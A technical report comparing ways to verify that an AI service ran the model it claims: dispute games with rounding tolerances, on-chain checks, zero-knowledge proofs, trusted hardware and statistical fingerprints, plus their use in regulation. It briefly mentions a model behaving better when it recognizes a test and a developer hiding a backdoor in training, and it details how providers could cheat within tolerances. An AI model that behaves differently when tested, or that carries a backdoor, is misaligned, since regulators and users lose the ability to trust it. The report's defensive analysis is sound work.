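A challenger reruns the computation and opens a dispute if its result differs from the provider's by more than the thresholds allow. The provider then cuts the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the numbers that enter and leave each slice. The challenger reruns the slices, compares the percentiles of the differences with their limits, and picks the first slice where any percentile is over its limit. The two sides repeat the process inside that slice until one operator remains. They can't search by comparing hashes, because two honest runs would have different hashes almost everywhere.

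By picking a slice, the challenger accepts the provider's numbers for everything before that slice. This keeps small unintentional differences from earlier in the model out of the dispute, but it also keeps out any small errors the provider deliberately added there, as long as they stayed within the thresholds.

Cutting the graph into more slices per round shortens the dispute. For BERT-large, a language model used in the tests to classify text, a dispute took about 11 rounds with two slices and about 3 with twelve. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices because using more makes the proofs larger and saves little additional time.

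### Judging the last operator

There are two ways to settle a dispute about a single operator, and the challenger chooses between them after recomputing the operator itself.

If any of the provider's numbers lies outside the theoretical rounding bound, the challenger demands a proof. The provider must prove that it computed a 32-bit reference result and the bound correctly, and that every number it claimed is within the bound. A provider whose numbers are outside the bound can't prove this, so it loses.

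If all the numbers are inside the bound, the challenger can still take the case to a committee of several members drawn from a pool. Each member reruns the operator and compares the results with the provider's using the measured thresholds. The committee then decides the case by majority vote.

In practice, the theoretical bound is useful only for proving that a provider deviated by a large amount. Staying within the bound doesn't clear a provider of smaller deviations, because the challenger can still go to the committee. For Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the theoretical bounds for most operators were around 0.001 to 0.01, while the differences between real GPUs were around 0.000001 to 0.00001. Yao and colleagues report that measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than theoretical ones for the two language models. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the measured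 and theoretical errors were much closer.

### What TAO costs

Yao and colleagues report that TAO adds 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. They measured this on 100 passages of text by comparing runs with and without the software settings that make a GPU's results more repeatable. As they describe the experiment, the figure covers only those settings, not the time spent recording intermediate results for a possible dispute.

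All the tests also used 32-bit arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB in that format and 16 GB in a 16-bit format. If a provider that uses 16 bits had to switch to 32 to join the scheme, its overhead would be far more than 0.3%.

The table shows the resources used in a dispute with two slices per round. The last column compares the challenger's computation with that of one run of the model.

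| Model | Rounds | Gas | Challenger's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.51 to 1.05 runs |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.50 to 1.06 runs |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 (image generation) | 12 | 2.07 million | 0.39 to 1.24 runs |
| Qwen3-8B (text generation) | 13 | 2.16 million | 0.46 to 1.00 runs |

The challenger's computation over all the rounds stays near one run of the model because each round covers about half as much of the model as the one before, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The amount varies because some operators require much more computation than others. The challenger must also run the whole model once to discover the problem, which brings its total to between 1.4 and 2.2 runs. These figures exclude the provider's work, the proof and the committee.

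Each extra round adds about 89,000 units of gas to a fixed amount of about 1 million, so a model with twice as many operators would need only one more round and about 4% more gas. Two million units is roughly what 100 ordinary Ethereum payments use, and a dispute in Agatha uses a similar amount.

Disputes should be rare, so the cost of posting every answer matters more. Each posting uses about 226,000 units, the same as 11 ordinary payments. At the block size used for Agatha, a service that posts a million answers a week would fill about 15,000 blocks a week. A large provider would have to post one Merkle root per batch of answers, as most recording schemes do.

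### Can a provider cheat within the tolerance?

Yao and colleagues tested whether a dishonest provider that knew the thresholds could change a model's output by adding errors small enough to pass each check. For each model, the table gives the highest success rate across the five groups of wrong answers they tried.

| Tolerance | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
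| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Strict bound | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

Averaged over all five groups, the rates under the strict bound were about 31% for BERT-large and 9% for Qwen3-8B. The rate for Qwen3-8B under the probabilistic bound was about 1.5%.

The measured thresholds clearly did best, and the attacks still failed when Yao and colleagues made these thresholds two and three times looser. It isn't clear whether this loosening came on top of the safety factor of 3 or was the same factor. In honest runs, the average difference between GPUs stayed about the same from the first operator to the last, apart from a few spikes, so ordinary rounding differences didn't accumulate.

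The 0% for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks, because the wrong tokens tested scored far below the winner on average. Yao and colleagues ranked the alternatives by how close their scores were to the winner's, divided them into fifths and picked one at random from each. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and most of them make no sense in a given sentence. Even in the closest fifth, the reported averages imply that the wrong token scored about 18 points below the winner. After softmax, that gap makes the wrong token about 66 million times less likely than the winner.

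The failed attempts under the measured thresholds still narrowed that gap by about 0.8 points on average. That is tiny compared with 18 but enough to reverse a choice in which the model prefers one token to another by 2 to 1. Choices that close are fairly common in ordinary text, and some of them matter, such as the choice between "yes" and "no" at the start of an answer about two medicines. The tests therefore show that small errors can't easily turn an answer into an arbitrary one, but they are much weaker evidence that small errors can't change a close decision.

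Yao and colleagues recognize that permitted differences can lead even honest machines to choose different tokens when the choice is close. They suggest committing in advance to a rule for near-ties, such as alphabetical order or a choice seeded by public data. Either rule would take the decision away from the provider. But everyone would have to agree on which tokens count as nearly tied, and two honest machines could disagree about that too.

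The Qwen3-8B tests also covered only the next token. For a full answer, the two sides would first find the earliest disputed token and then search that token's graph. In a long answer, a dishonest provider has many tokens it could alter, and changing an early one can change everything after it.

### The strict bound is the easiest to exploit

The mathematically strictest bound let through the most cheating because it has to cover the worst rounding that any honest machine could produce, in any order of addition. Rounding errors on real machines never come close to this worst case, and a dishonest provider can use the whole difference to alter results without exceeding the bound.

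The tighter tolerances remove most of that room but require more assumptions. The measured thresholds, for example, rely on the calibration GPUs and inputs being similar to the ones in use, and TAO enforces these thresholds through a committee that must have an honest majority.

| Tolerance | What the verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bound | That the hardware follows the arithmetic standard | Most room for deliberate errors |
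| Probabilistic bound | Also that rounding errors mostly cancel | Can reject an honest provider if they don't |
| Measured thresholds | The calibration and most of the committee | Fails if the set-up changes or the committee is corrupt |

The committee needs the most care because, if 30% of a large pool is dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority about 16% of the time. With 21 members, the chance falls to about 2.6%. TAO can use large committees because each member reruns just one operator, an advantage over schemes where every member reruns the whole model.

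The payments could also bias the verdict. When a customer or rival brings a challenge, committee members receive a fixed fee whatever they decide. In the random audits that TAO also allows, members receive a service fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict. Under TAO's formulas, these amounts need not be equal. If five members shared half of a $16 penalty, each would earn $1.60 for a conviction, possibly many times the fee for an acquittal. Paying the same amount for either verdict would be safer.

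A regulator who suspects a swapped model may not need the committee. Yao and colleagues say that model swaps and undeclared quantization usually fall far outside the theoretical bounds. This is plausible for a smaller model or for weights cut to 4 bits. It is less clear for a provider that quietly uses BF16 instead of 32-bit numbers. Rounding to BF16 changes a value near 1 by at most about 0.004, and many of the theoretical bounds for Qwen3-8B are about that large. Their attack tests used deliberate small errors, so they don't show whether a switch to BF16 would exceed the bounds.

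They also argue that tampering with an answer wouldn't pay, because finding errors that pass the checks costs much more than the provider earns for the job. This calculation counts only the customer's payment as income. A provider secretly paid by a drug company to recommend its product has another source of income, and so does a state that wants a particular answer. In these cases, the cost of finding such errors gives little protection against tampering.

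### What else has to hold

Someone outside the provider must be able to rerun the model, though Yao and colleagues suggest authorized verifiers could do this when the weights are private. The challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider. TAO doesn't depend on the challenger being honest, because a challenger that brings a false case loses its deposit.

The theoretical bounds also depend on the hardware following the IEEE 754 arithmetic standard, which NVIDIA's matrix units don't. In the tests, Yao and colleagues turned off TF32, a mode that shortens 32-bit inputs so that these units can multiply them faster. Commercial services rely heavily on the matrix units, so the bounds would need to account for the units' rounding before these services could use them.

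The provider may reorder additions or merge several operators into one routine for speed, as long as the arithmetic still follows the standard. It may also change the mathematics, for example by using quantization or stopping early on easy inputs, but only if it commits to the change openly and someone calibrates that version separately.

New hardware or software can push an honest provider's results past the thresholds. Yao and colleagues call this a minor limitation and propose taking new measurements for each new set-up as routine maintenance. It could be more serious, because an update that changed results as much as Cankaya measured between two versions of NVIDIA's software would probably trigger disputes across a whole service. A dishonest provider could also blame a failed check on an update, so providers should have to declare and calibrate each new version before using it.

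The parties also need a coordinator that records commitments accurately and enforces deadlines. Yao and colleagues state that TAO "does *not* rely on blockchain-specific assumptions", so a regulator could do this instead of Ethereum. That would eliminate gas fees, and if the regulator also reran the last operator, there would be no need for an honest committee, but everyone would have to trust the regulator. The results on rounding would still hold, because they don't depend on where the commitments are stored.

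The tests were fairly narrow. Yao and colleagues tested their own system on models with at most 8 billion parameters. They ran the contracts on Holesky, an Ethereum test network whose currency is worthless, so they could measure gas but not whether real money would attract challengers. They left out network delays. In the attack tests, the provider cheated but the challenger, committee and coordinator all followed the rules.

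### Comparing numbers on the ledger itself

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest other system, a network in which many independent machines run a language model together. Several machines hold each segment of the model. For every request, the network randomly picks one machine per segment to do the work and others to check it, so checking doesn't depend on a challenger coming forward.

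The checkers work faster than the original machines because they already have the finished answer, so each can run the question and answer through its segment in a single pass. A checker then posts a Merkle root of its intermediate values for the last token. After that, a second random draw chooses which of those values it must reveal. A lazy checker can't prepare for this draw because it has to commit to all its values first.

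A smart contract compares the revealed values with the provider's. In TAO, the parties and the committee make this comparison, so Wang and colleagues do more of the checking on the ledger. This is feasible because the contract checks only a small sample, and each value's proof has 8 to 10 hashes.

The tolerance is a set of limits on how the sampled values may differ. For example, fewer than 8% may have different exponents, and the average difference must be within 0.02 of zero. Wang and colleagues chose the limits by running Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. In a sample of 1,024 values, about 3% had different exponents when both machines ran the full model, versus about 17% when one ran a quantized copy.

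The separation is clear, but it comes from one model and one pair of machines. Small samples also leave less room for error. In the smallest sample from an honest machine, 3 of 64 values (4.7%) had different exponents. The stricter limit that checkers apply off the ledger is 5%, so one more mismatch would have made the honest machine fail.

The paper's formula for the number of samples is also too optimistic. If a false computation makes a share α of the values visibly wrong, it gives

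n ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ)

for a chance of at most δ that the cheating goes unnoticed. With α at 10% and δ at one in a thousand, about 70 samples are enough. But this assumes that a single wrong value leads to rejection, whereas the contract accepts a result if a large enough share of the samples agree. The required number is therefore higher, and if the contract tolerates 10% of mismatches, even a very large sample won't reliably catch this provider.

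#### How cheap is checking every answer?

Wang and colleagues say that checking takes about 1% of the resources needed to run the model, but their timings suggest a little more. A request with a 512-token question and a 128-token answer took 1.37 seconds, of which the checkers' pass took 33 milliseconds and the ledger 15, together 3.5% of the total, though Wang and colleagues also report an average of 0.78%. Checking would probably take a larger share at a busy commercial service, where processing many customers' requests together already makes generating text more efficient.

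Each inference needs two transactions, which together use 242,000 units of gas and cost about $0.004 on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum. TAO uses almost as much gas to post an answer that nobody has checked.

#### Who can appeal?

The system assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, but a small random committee can have a dishonest majority. Wang and colleagues therefore let a rejected provider appeal to a second, larger committee. If the second committee accepts the result, the checkers who voted to reject it lose deposits. An honest provider has good reason to appeal, since a larger committee is more likely to have an honest majority.

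The appeal to a second committee protects providers better than customers. If a corrupt committee accepts a false answer, the provider has no reason to appeal. The remaining safeguard is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof of the error that any honest checker may submit and the contract can verify. But Wang and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such proofs take too much computing to be practical for models of this kind. Letting customers or honest checkers appeal to the second committee as well would provide much of the missing protection.

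### Does any ledger hold true interval bounds?

No published system appears to post bounds from interval arithmetic to a ledger. A few projects let a contract apply a tolerance, but to something other than rounding error.

Crynux's *inference task validation*, part of the documentation for a network that generates images, describes a check based on *perceptual hashes*. Unlike SHA-256, a perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar values. Each machine posts the hash of its image, and the blockchain counts the bits in which two hashes differ. It treats the images as the same if that number is under a threshold. Crynux acknowledges that a higher threshold makes it easier to pass off a counterfeit. A model that needs less computation but draws a nearly identical picture might pass at any useful threshold, because the check measures only how the picture looks.

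*PolyLink* (2025), a platform for running language models on scattered small devices, has validators score the quality of each model. A contract takes the median score and fines any validator whose score is too far from it, so the tolerance applies to opinions about quality. This could discourage careless scoring, but also punishes a validator who is right when most of the others are wrong.

Other ledger systems avoid tolerances by requiring an exact match. In *EigenAI*, committee members rerun the computation behind a disputed answer inside protected hardware and vote on whether every byte matches, and a two-thirds majority settles the dispute. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) uses a dispute game that finds first the layer and then the matrix multiplication where two runs diverge. It needs software settings that make honest runs identical to the last bit.

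TAO's theoretical check comes closest to an interval on a ledger, because it sets a lower and an upper limit for each number in an operator's output. But the ledger stores only a hash covering the measured thresholds. The parties calculate the theoretical limits when a dispute reaches the last operator, because the limits depend on that operator's inputs.

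## How do cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and statistical checks compare?

TAO and the other dispute schemes need someone outside the provider who can rerun the model, which is difficult when the weights are secret. Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware let an outsider check an answer without rerunning the model. Statistical checks still require a rerun, but it takes little compute and tolerates rounding differences, and they need neither a ledger nor a committee.

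### How a proof can replace a rerun

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce that answer from the customer's question. A regulator can check the proof without having the weights, and learns nothing about them except that the claim is true.

Checking can take far less work than computing. Suppose the provider multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and claims that the result is C. Recomputing C in the usual way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. The verifier can instead pick a list r of 4,096 random numbers and compare

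A × (B × r) with C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides match. If C contains a wrong number, say in column 7, then whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of the seventh makes the two sides match. Each random number has 2 billion possible values, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

Proofs of inference extend this idea to a whole network. Several of these systems use the *sumcheck protocol*, in which the verifier reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about one random combination of that layer's inputs. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, working backward from the answer to the question. For steps like softmax, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. The provider gets the random numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, so the verifier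 doesn't have to be present to choose them.

Proofs usually need whole numbers. With floating-point rounding, the two sides of the matrix check would differ slightly even for an honest provider. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to an integer version and calculate in a *finite field*, where numbers wrap around at a prime p like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses p = 2,130,706,433, a little less than 2^31.

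Because p + 5 wraps to 5, a dishonest provider could submit a value that is wrong by exactly p without being detected. Solberg prevents this by limiting the size of every intermediate value. For example, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers always stays below 2^29, so it can't wrap.

### How practical is FlashProve?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released an open-source prototype called FlashProve at the start of November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. A request of 1,024 tokens, the longest it supports, therefore needs about 9 seconds of GPU time. (The customer would wait longer,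 because the reported speed is for batches of 24 requests, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes.)

Each proof is about 19 MB. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread, and doesn't require a GPU. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and must repeat this after roughly 16 million requests.

This is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, more than 5,000 times as long. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code. As recently as 2025, Wang and colleagues described the overhead of such proofs as several orders of magnitude.

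FlashProve's overhead is now about 70 to 95 times. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic measured this against the GPU time that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, takes to process a prompt. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate a reply one token at a time, which is slower. For requests with long replies, the overhead would be smaller if the comparison included the GPU time for generating them.

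A regulator also needs proofs for only a sample of answers. If she picks one request in a hundred, the proofs add only 70% to 95% to the computation needed for prompt processing. The provider would have to commit to its answers before she picks, as in any random audit.

Solberg, who is building a competing system, notes that by default the proof checks only one token of the reply, the integer model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, so there seems to be little reason to check only one.

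Anthropic and its collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a proof assistant. The proofs don't cover the fast C++ verifier, although it agreed with a slower Lean version in every test. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code match. Errors in the verifier are the most serious for an auditor, because the verifier could then accept a false claim. A faulty prover can't cause that on its own, but it could leak information about the weights. Infobae reports that the time needed to generate a proof might also leak information, and that the design doesn't hide the model's architecture.

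### When the integer model gives a different answer

Anthropic's researchers also scored 192 replies that ordinary floating-point software had generated. Ticong reports that not one of them matched the integer model's top choice at every position. (The researchers compared the tokens without generating full proofs.)

Small differences per token are enough to explain this. According to Solberg, Anthropic found that the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 10-token reply would match in full about half the time, and a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand times.

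A strict check would therefore reject nearly every honest reply of ordinary length from a floating-point service. Rounding causes the same problem for hashes, but it is worse here because converting a model to integers changes its results much more than adding numbers in a different order does.

The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to its customers. Solberg did this with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and wrote software that runs the integer version at a reasonable speed. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and would cost 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where the reply ends. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

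But the integer model predicts text less well than the original. Its top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss was smaller for two newer Qwen3 models, whose integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, which is too big to send with every answer. For now, Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

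The alternative is to allow some differences, which again raises the question of how much a dishonest provider could change while staying within the tolerance. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one possible approach. (Despite the name, this preprint is by an independent researcher, not Anthropic.) The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model, records intermediate results, and then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation stayed within a rounding bound, much as TAO checks a disputed operator.

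If a share σ of the computing is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. Song wants to keep the chance of a successful fraud below 2^−40 even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts, so each attempt must succeed with probability below 2^−104. When σ is one half, 105 samples are enough, but when σ is 10%, the proof needs 691. (Song's design draws three such sets of samples.)

The default is one half, so a provider could skip almost half the computation on every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating affects more of the computation than this. For instance, sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong.

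The rounding bound also allows some cheating. When a model processes a long text, it gives most earlier tokens almost no weight, so a provider could ignore many of them and stay within the bound. Song measured how much computation this could save on a model with 4 billion parameters, assuming the provider knew exactly which tokens to ignore. The saving was 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate quantity reduced it to 19% to 37%.

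Song reports no false alarms on honest runs in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song hasn't finished proving that this version is zero-knowledge.

### Could a provider prove how it trained a model?

Training is much harder to prove, because a large run repeats the model's computation millions of times and keeps changing the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proving a run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026 they proposed a design that they expect to add less than 10% to the cost of training, but nobody has built it.

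Before training, the developer would commit to the data, the architecture and the starting weights on a public ledger. During the run, it would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and link the hashes in a chain. Devices on the cluster's network would supply independent evidence that the work took place. An auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun each one and prove that the results match the earlier hashes.

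The proof would apply to the GPU's real 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This would avoid the mismatch with an integer model, but only if every run of a step gives exactly the same numbers. Making training repeatable is the largest expense in the estimate:

| Change to training | Estimated cost on a $100 million run |
|---|---|
| Making every step exactly repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
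| Hashing the intermediate values | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Storing the weights for the last 100 steps (81 TB) | Negligible |
| Total | About $2 million to $10 million |

The first row relies on measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply to a model with 405 billion. Large runs often split individual layers across several GPUs, and the existing way to make that repeatable reduces communication speed by 64% to 89%. The total also excludes proof generation.

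They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, but they list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only part of the network for each token. Both are important in current systems. The estimate is useful as a target, but a regulator shouldn't plan around it yet.

A narrower approach is to certify only the result of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that covers a single run of the finished model, so the work needed to produce it doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But the proof doesn't check those steps, so a regulator can't use it to find out how much computing the developer used.

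### Proving only a sample

Providers can also save money by proving less about each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the values along them.

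*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that committing to a run of Llama-2-7B takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a complete proof in an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds. The sampled proof is larger, at about 1.7 MB compared with 183 kB. The client needs only a commitment to the weights, but the provider presumably has to reveal the weights along each path, so the method doesn't hide them completely.

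In exchange, the verifier gives up some soundness. The method relies on a statistical property of neural networks: models that behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues found this property in the models they tested, and their attempts to forge convincing values failed. This evidence is weaker than a proof that no forgery can succeed, because someone may find a better attack. They recommend the method when there are many audits, so that even a modest chance of detection adds up, or when providers face penalties.

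*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies cryptographic proofs to only some of a model's layers. Its largest test was a single run of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Every sampling method depends on who chooses the sample. Suppose a model has 80 layers, a provider falsifies 40 of them, and the proof covers 8 at random. The provider escapes detection about once in 380 attempts. If the sample comes from a hash of the provider's own commitment, the provider can keep changing an irrelevant byte until it gets a sample that misses every falsified layer, which might take minutes. To prevent this, the provider can post its commitment to a ledger or transparency log, and the sample can come from public random numbers released later.

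### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids the rounding problem because the chip signs a statement about the software, so nobody has to compare numerical results.

The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the protected area starts up, the chip hashes the software loaded into it. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, so the provider can't reuse an old signature. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved software. If that software can load only the approved weights, the signature also covers the model.

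The chip can also encrypt the protected area's memory, which hides the weights and the customer's question from whoever owns the machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces research on using trusted hardware this way to protect model weights and users' data. Trusted hardware also adds far less overhead than a proof, if EQTY Lab's figure of 10% is right.

Trusted hardware requires the verifier to trust the chip maker. Song points out that the verifier depends on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and its protection against *side channels*, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Anyone who extracts the key from one chip can sign false statements about any computation. In an audit, the suspect often has the chip in its own building and can spend months trying to extract the key. The manufacturer could also sign false statements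 itself, perhaps because its government demands them.

A regulator checking on an ordinary company may accept these risks, since breaking into a chip would probably cost the company more than serving the right model. The risks are a much bigger problem between rival states. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the technology, and they estimate that developing and deploying chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

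### Statistical checks without a ledger

A verifier who has the model's weights may not need cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, ICML 2025), the provider saves a short fingerprint of the model's internal values as it answers. The verifier later runs the model herself and checks whether her values are close enough to the fingerprint.

The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing the values directly takes 262 KB for Llama 3.1-8B. In the tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and never rejected an honest run, even when the provider and verifier used different kinds of GPU. Checking was also significantly faster than generating the answer. According to an earlier version of the paper, *TopLoc* (2025), a cryptographic proof system of the time would have needed about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token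 reply and 18 days to check it.

A perfect score is encouraging, but it covers only the substitutions tested. A provider might still be able to design a computation that matches the fingerprint. Yao and colleagues tried this kind of attack against TAO.

*DiFR*, another statistical method, uses the random numbers that a model uses to choose its tokens. The verifier can check the choices as well as the scores if the provider has to generate these numbers from a seed she knows. For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the rule is to choose "yes" when the random number is below the probability of "yes". If the number is 0.63, the model must choose "no", but a quantized copy that gives "yes" 65% would choose "yes".

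The copy chooses differently whenever the random number falls between 0.60 and 0.65, which happens 5% of the time. An honest machine whose rounding shifts the probability by 0.1 percentage points differs only 0.1% of the time. If every token were like this one, 300 tokens would contain about 15 mismatches from the copy but usually none from the honest machine. A verifier who rejects any reply with five or more mismatches would wrongly reject about one honest reply in 65,000 and miss fewer than one in a thousand replies from the copy.

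A provider who knows the limit could still use the copy for a fifth of the tokens and pass about three-quarters of the time, but it would save much less money. (*SPEX*, short for "statistical proof of execution", applies the idea of rechecking random samples to computation more generally.)

These methods need more access than most outsiders have. Song points out that the verifier needs the weights, the full text the model received and the sampling seed, none of which the customer of a closed service has. A regulator could require the provider to hand them over or let her run the check on its premises. For the question about two medicines, this is probably the easiest good option, because a regulator who tested the model before release may already have that access. Customers who want to check for themselves would need trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof.

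The table compares these methods with ledger-based methods. All the test results come from the people who proposed or built the methods.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Do the weights stay secret? | Cost | Largest model tested, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger record | The record hasn't changed since its timestamp | The ledger, and the provider for the record's accuracy | Yes | Under 50 microseconds per event | Cost doesn't depend on model size; Nakrani, Kao, Bindschaedler and colleagues |
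| Dispute game with exact matching (Verde) | Nobody has shown the result to be false | At least one honest party who reruns the model | Not from those who rerun it | Computing takes about twice as long | 8 billion parameters, arithmetic only; Arun and colleagues |
| TAO | Nobody has shown an error beyond the tolerance | A challenger, the calibration and most of the committee | Not from challengers | 0.3% more running time, excluding disputes | 8 billion; Yao and colleagues |
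| FlashProve | The committed integer model would choose this token | The cryptography and the verifier software | Yes, but not the architecture | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prompt processing | 400 billion; Anthropic and collaborators |
| Sable | The committed integer model produced the whole reply | The cryptography and the verifier software | No, about 20,000 proofs reveal them | 41 to 50 times the computing time | 32 billion; Solberg |
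| Sampled paths | The run was probably consistent with the committed model | The cryptography and a statistical assumption | Partly | Milliseconds, and about 1.7 MB per proof | 7 billion; Anchuri and colleagues |
| Trusted hardware (Verifiable Compute) | A genuine chip ran the approved software | The chip maker | Yes | 10% of the computing | A brain-imaging model; EQTY Lab |
| TOPLOC | Internal values were close to the approved model's | Her own rerun and the chosen tolerance | Not from the verifier | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a fast rerun | At least 8 billion; Ong and colleagues |

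## Which claims in AI governance could rest on these methods?

Regulators and governments usually want to know about more than one answer from a model. They may ask about a whole service, a whole training run, or everything that another country's chips did last year. Ledgers, error bounds and dispute games can support some claims of this scope well and others hardly at all. Much depends on whether the party being audited could gain by leaving something out of the record.

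### Is the deployed model the one the regulator tested?

The methods best suit the claim that a running AI service is the same one the regulator tested. When the regulator tests the model, the provider commits to everything that shapes an answer, including the weights, instructions, filters and hardware settings. Once the service is running, the regulator can audit random answers against that commitment. A ledger or transparency log keeps the provider from changing the answers before the audit, and an error bound allows for rounding.

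An auditor who can rerun the model herself hardly needs a dispute game, but the game could help if the provider contests her finding in court. An expert would then have to check only one operator in the computation in front of the judge.

Updates are a bigger problem than cheating. If the provider changes its service every week and an evaluation takes a month, the deployed system will never be the one that was evaluated. The hashes will show that something changed, but not whether the change matters, so the regulator needs a rule for which updates require a new test. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. A rerun can show that the same model answered a customer, but not that it behaved as well as it did in the test.

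### Did the provider keep the required logs?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor the systems in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

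Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the systems. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

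The three articles don't require a distributed ledger, or even mention hashes or digital signatures. A provider could comply with an ordinary database. Anchoring the logs would be an easy way to provide evidence that nobody edited them later, but it wouldn't show that the system recorded every event. Error bounds and dispute games matter only if somebody doubts that a logged output came from the logged input.

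The six-month minimum also limits what anchoring can achieve. If a complaint arrives in the seventh month, the provider may have lawfully deleted the log, leaving only a hash.

### Did a training run follow its specification?

A developer might promise to leave certain data out of training, such as papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. Before the run, it commits to the data, code, starting weights and random seeds, and during the run it commits to checkpoints, as in Verde. An auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints, and a dispute game can settle any disagreement.

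Restarting each stretch from committed weights keeps rounding differences small, since they build up over only one stretch. But if the auditor allows a tolerance, the developer can use all of it in every stretch. In a run with 10,000 stretches, the developer could push the weights slightly in the same direction 10,000 times and pass every check. The attack tests on TAO covered single answers, so they don't show how much this could change a model. Exact matching removes the problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for training despite the overhead.

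Random checks are also weak against small, concentrated violations. If the developer uses 100 of a million training steps to plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers), an auditor who checks 3,000 steps at random has only about a 26% chance of checking at least one of them.

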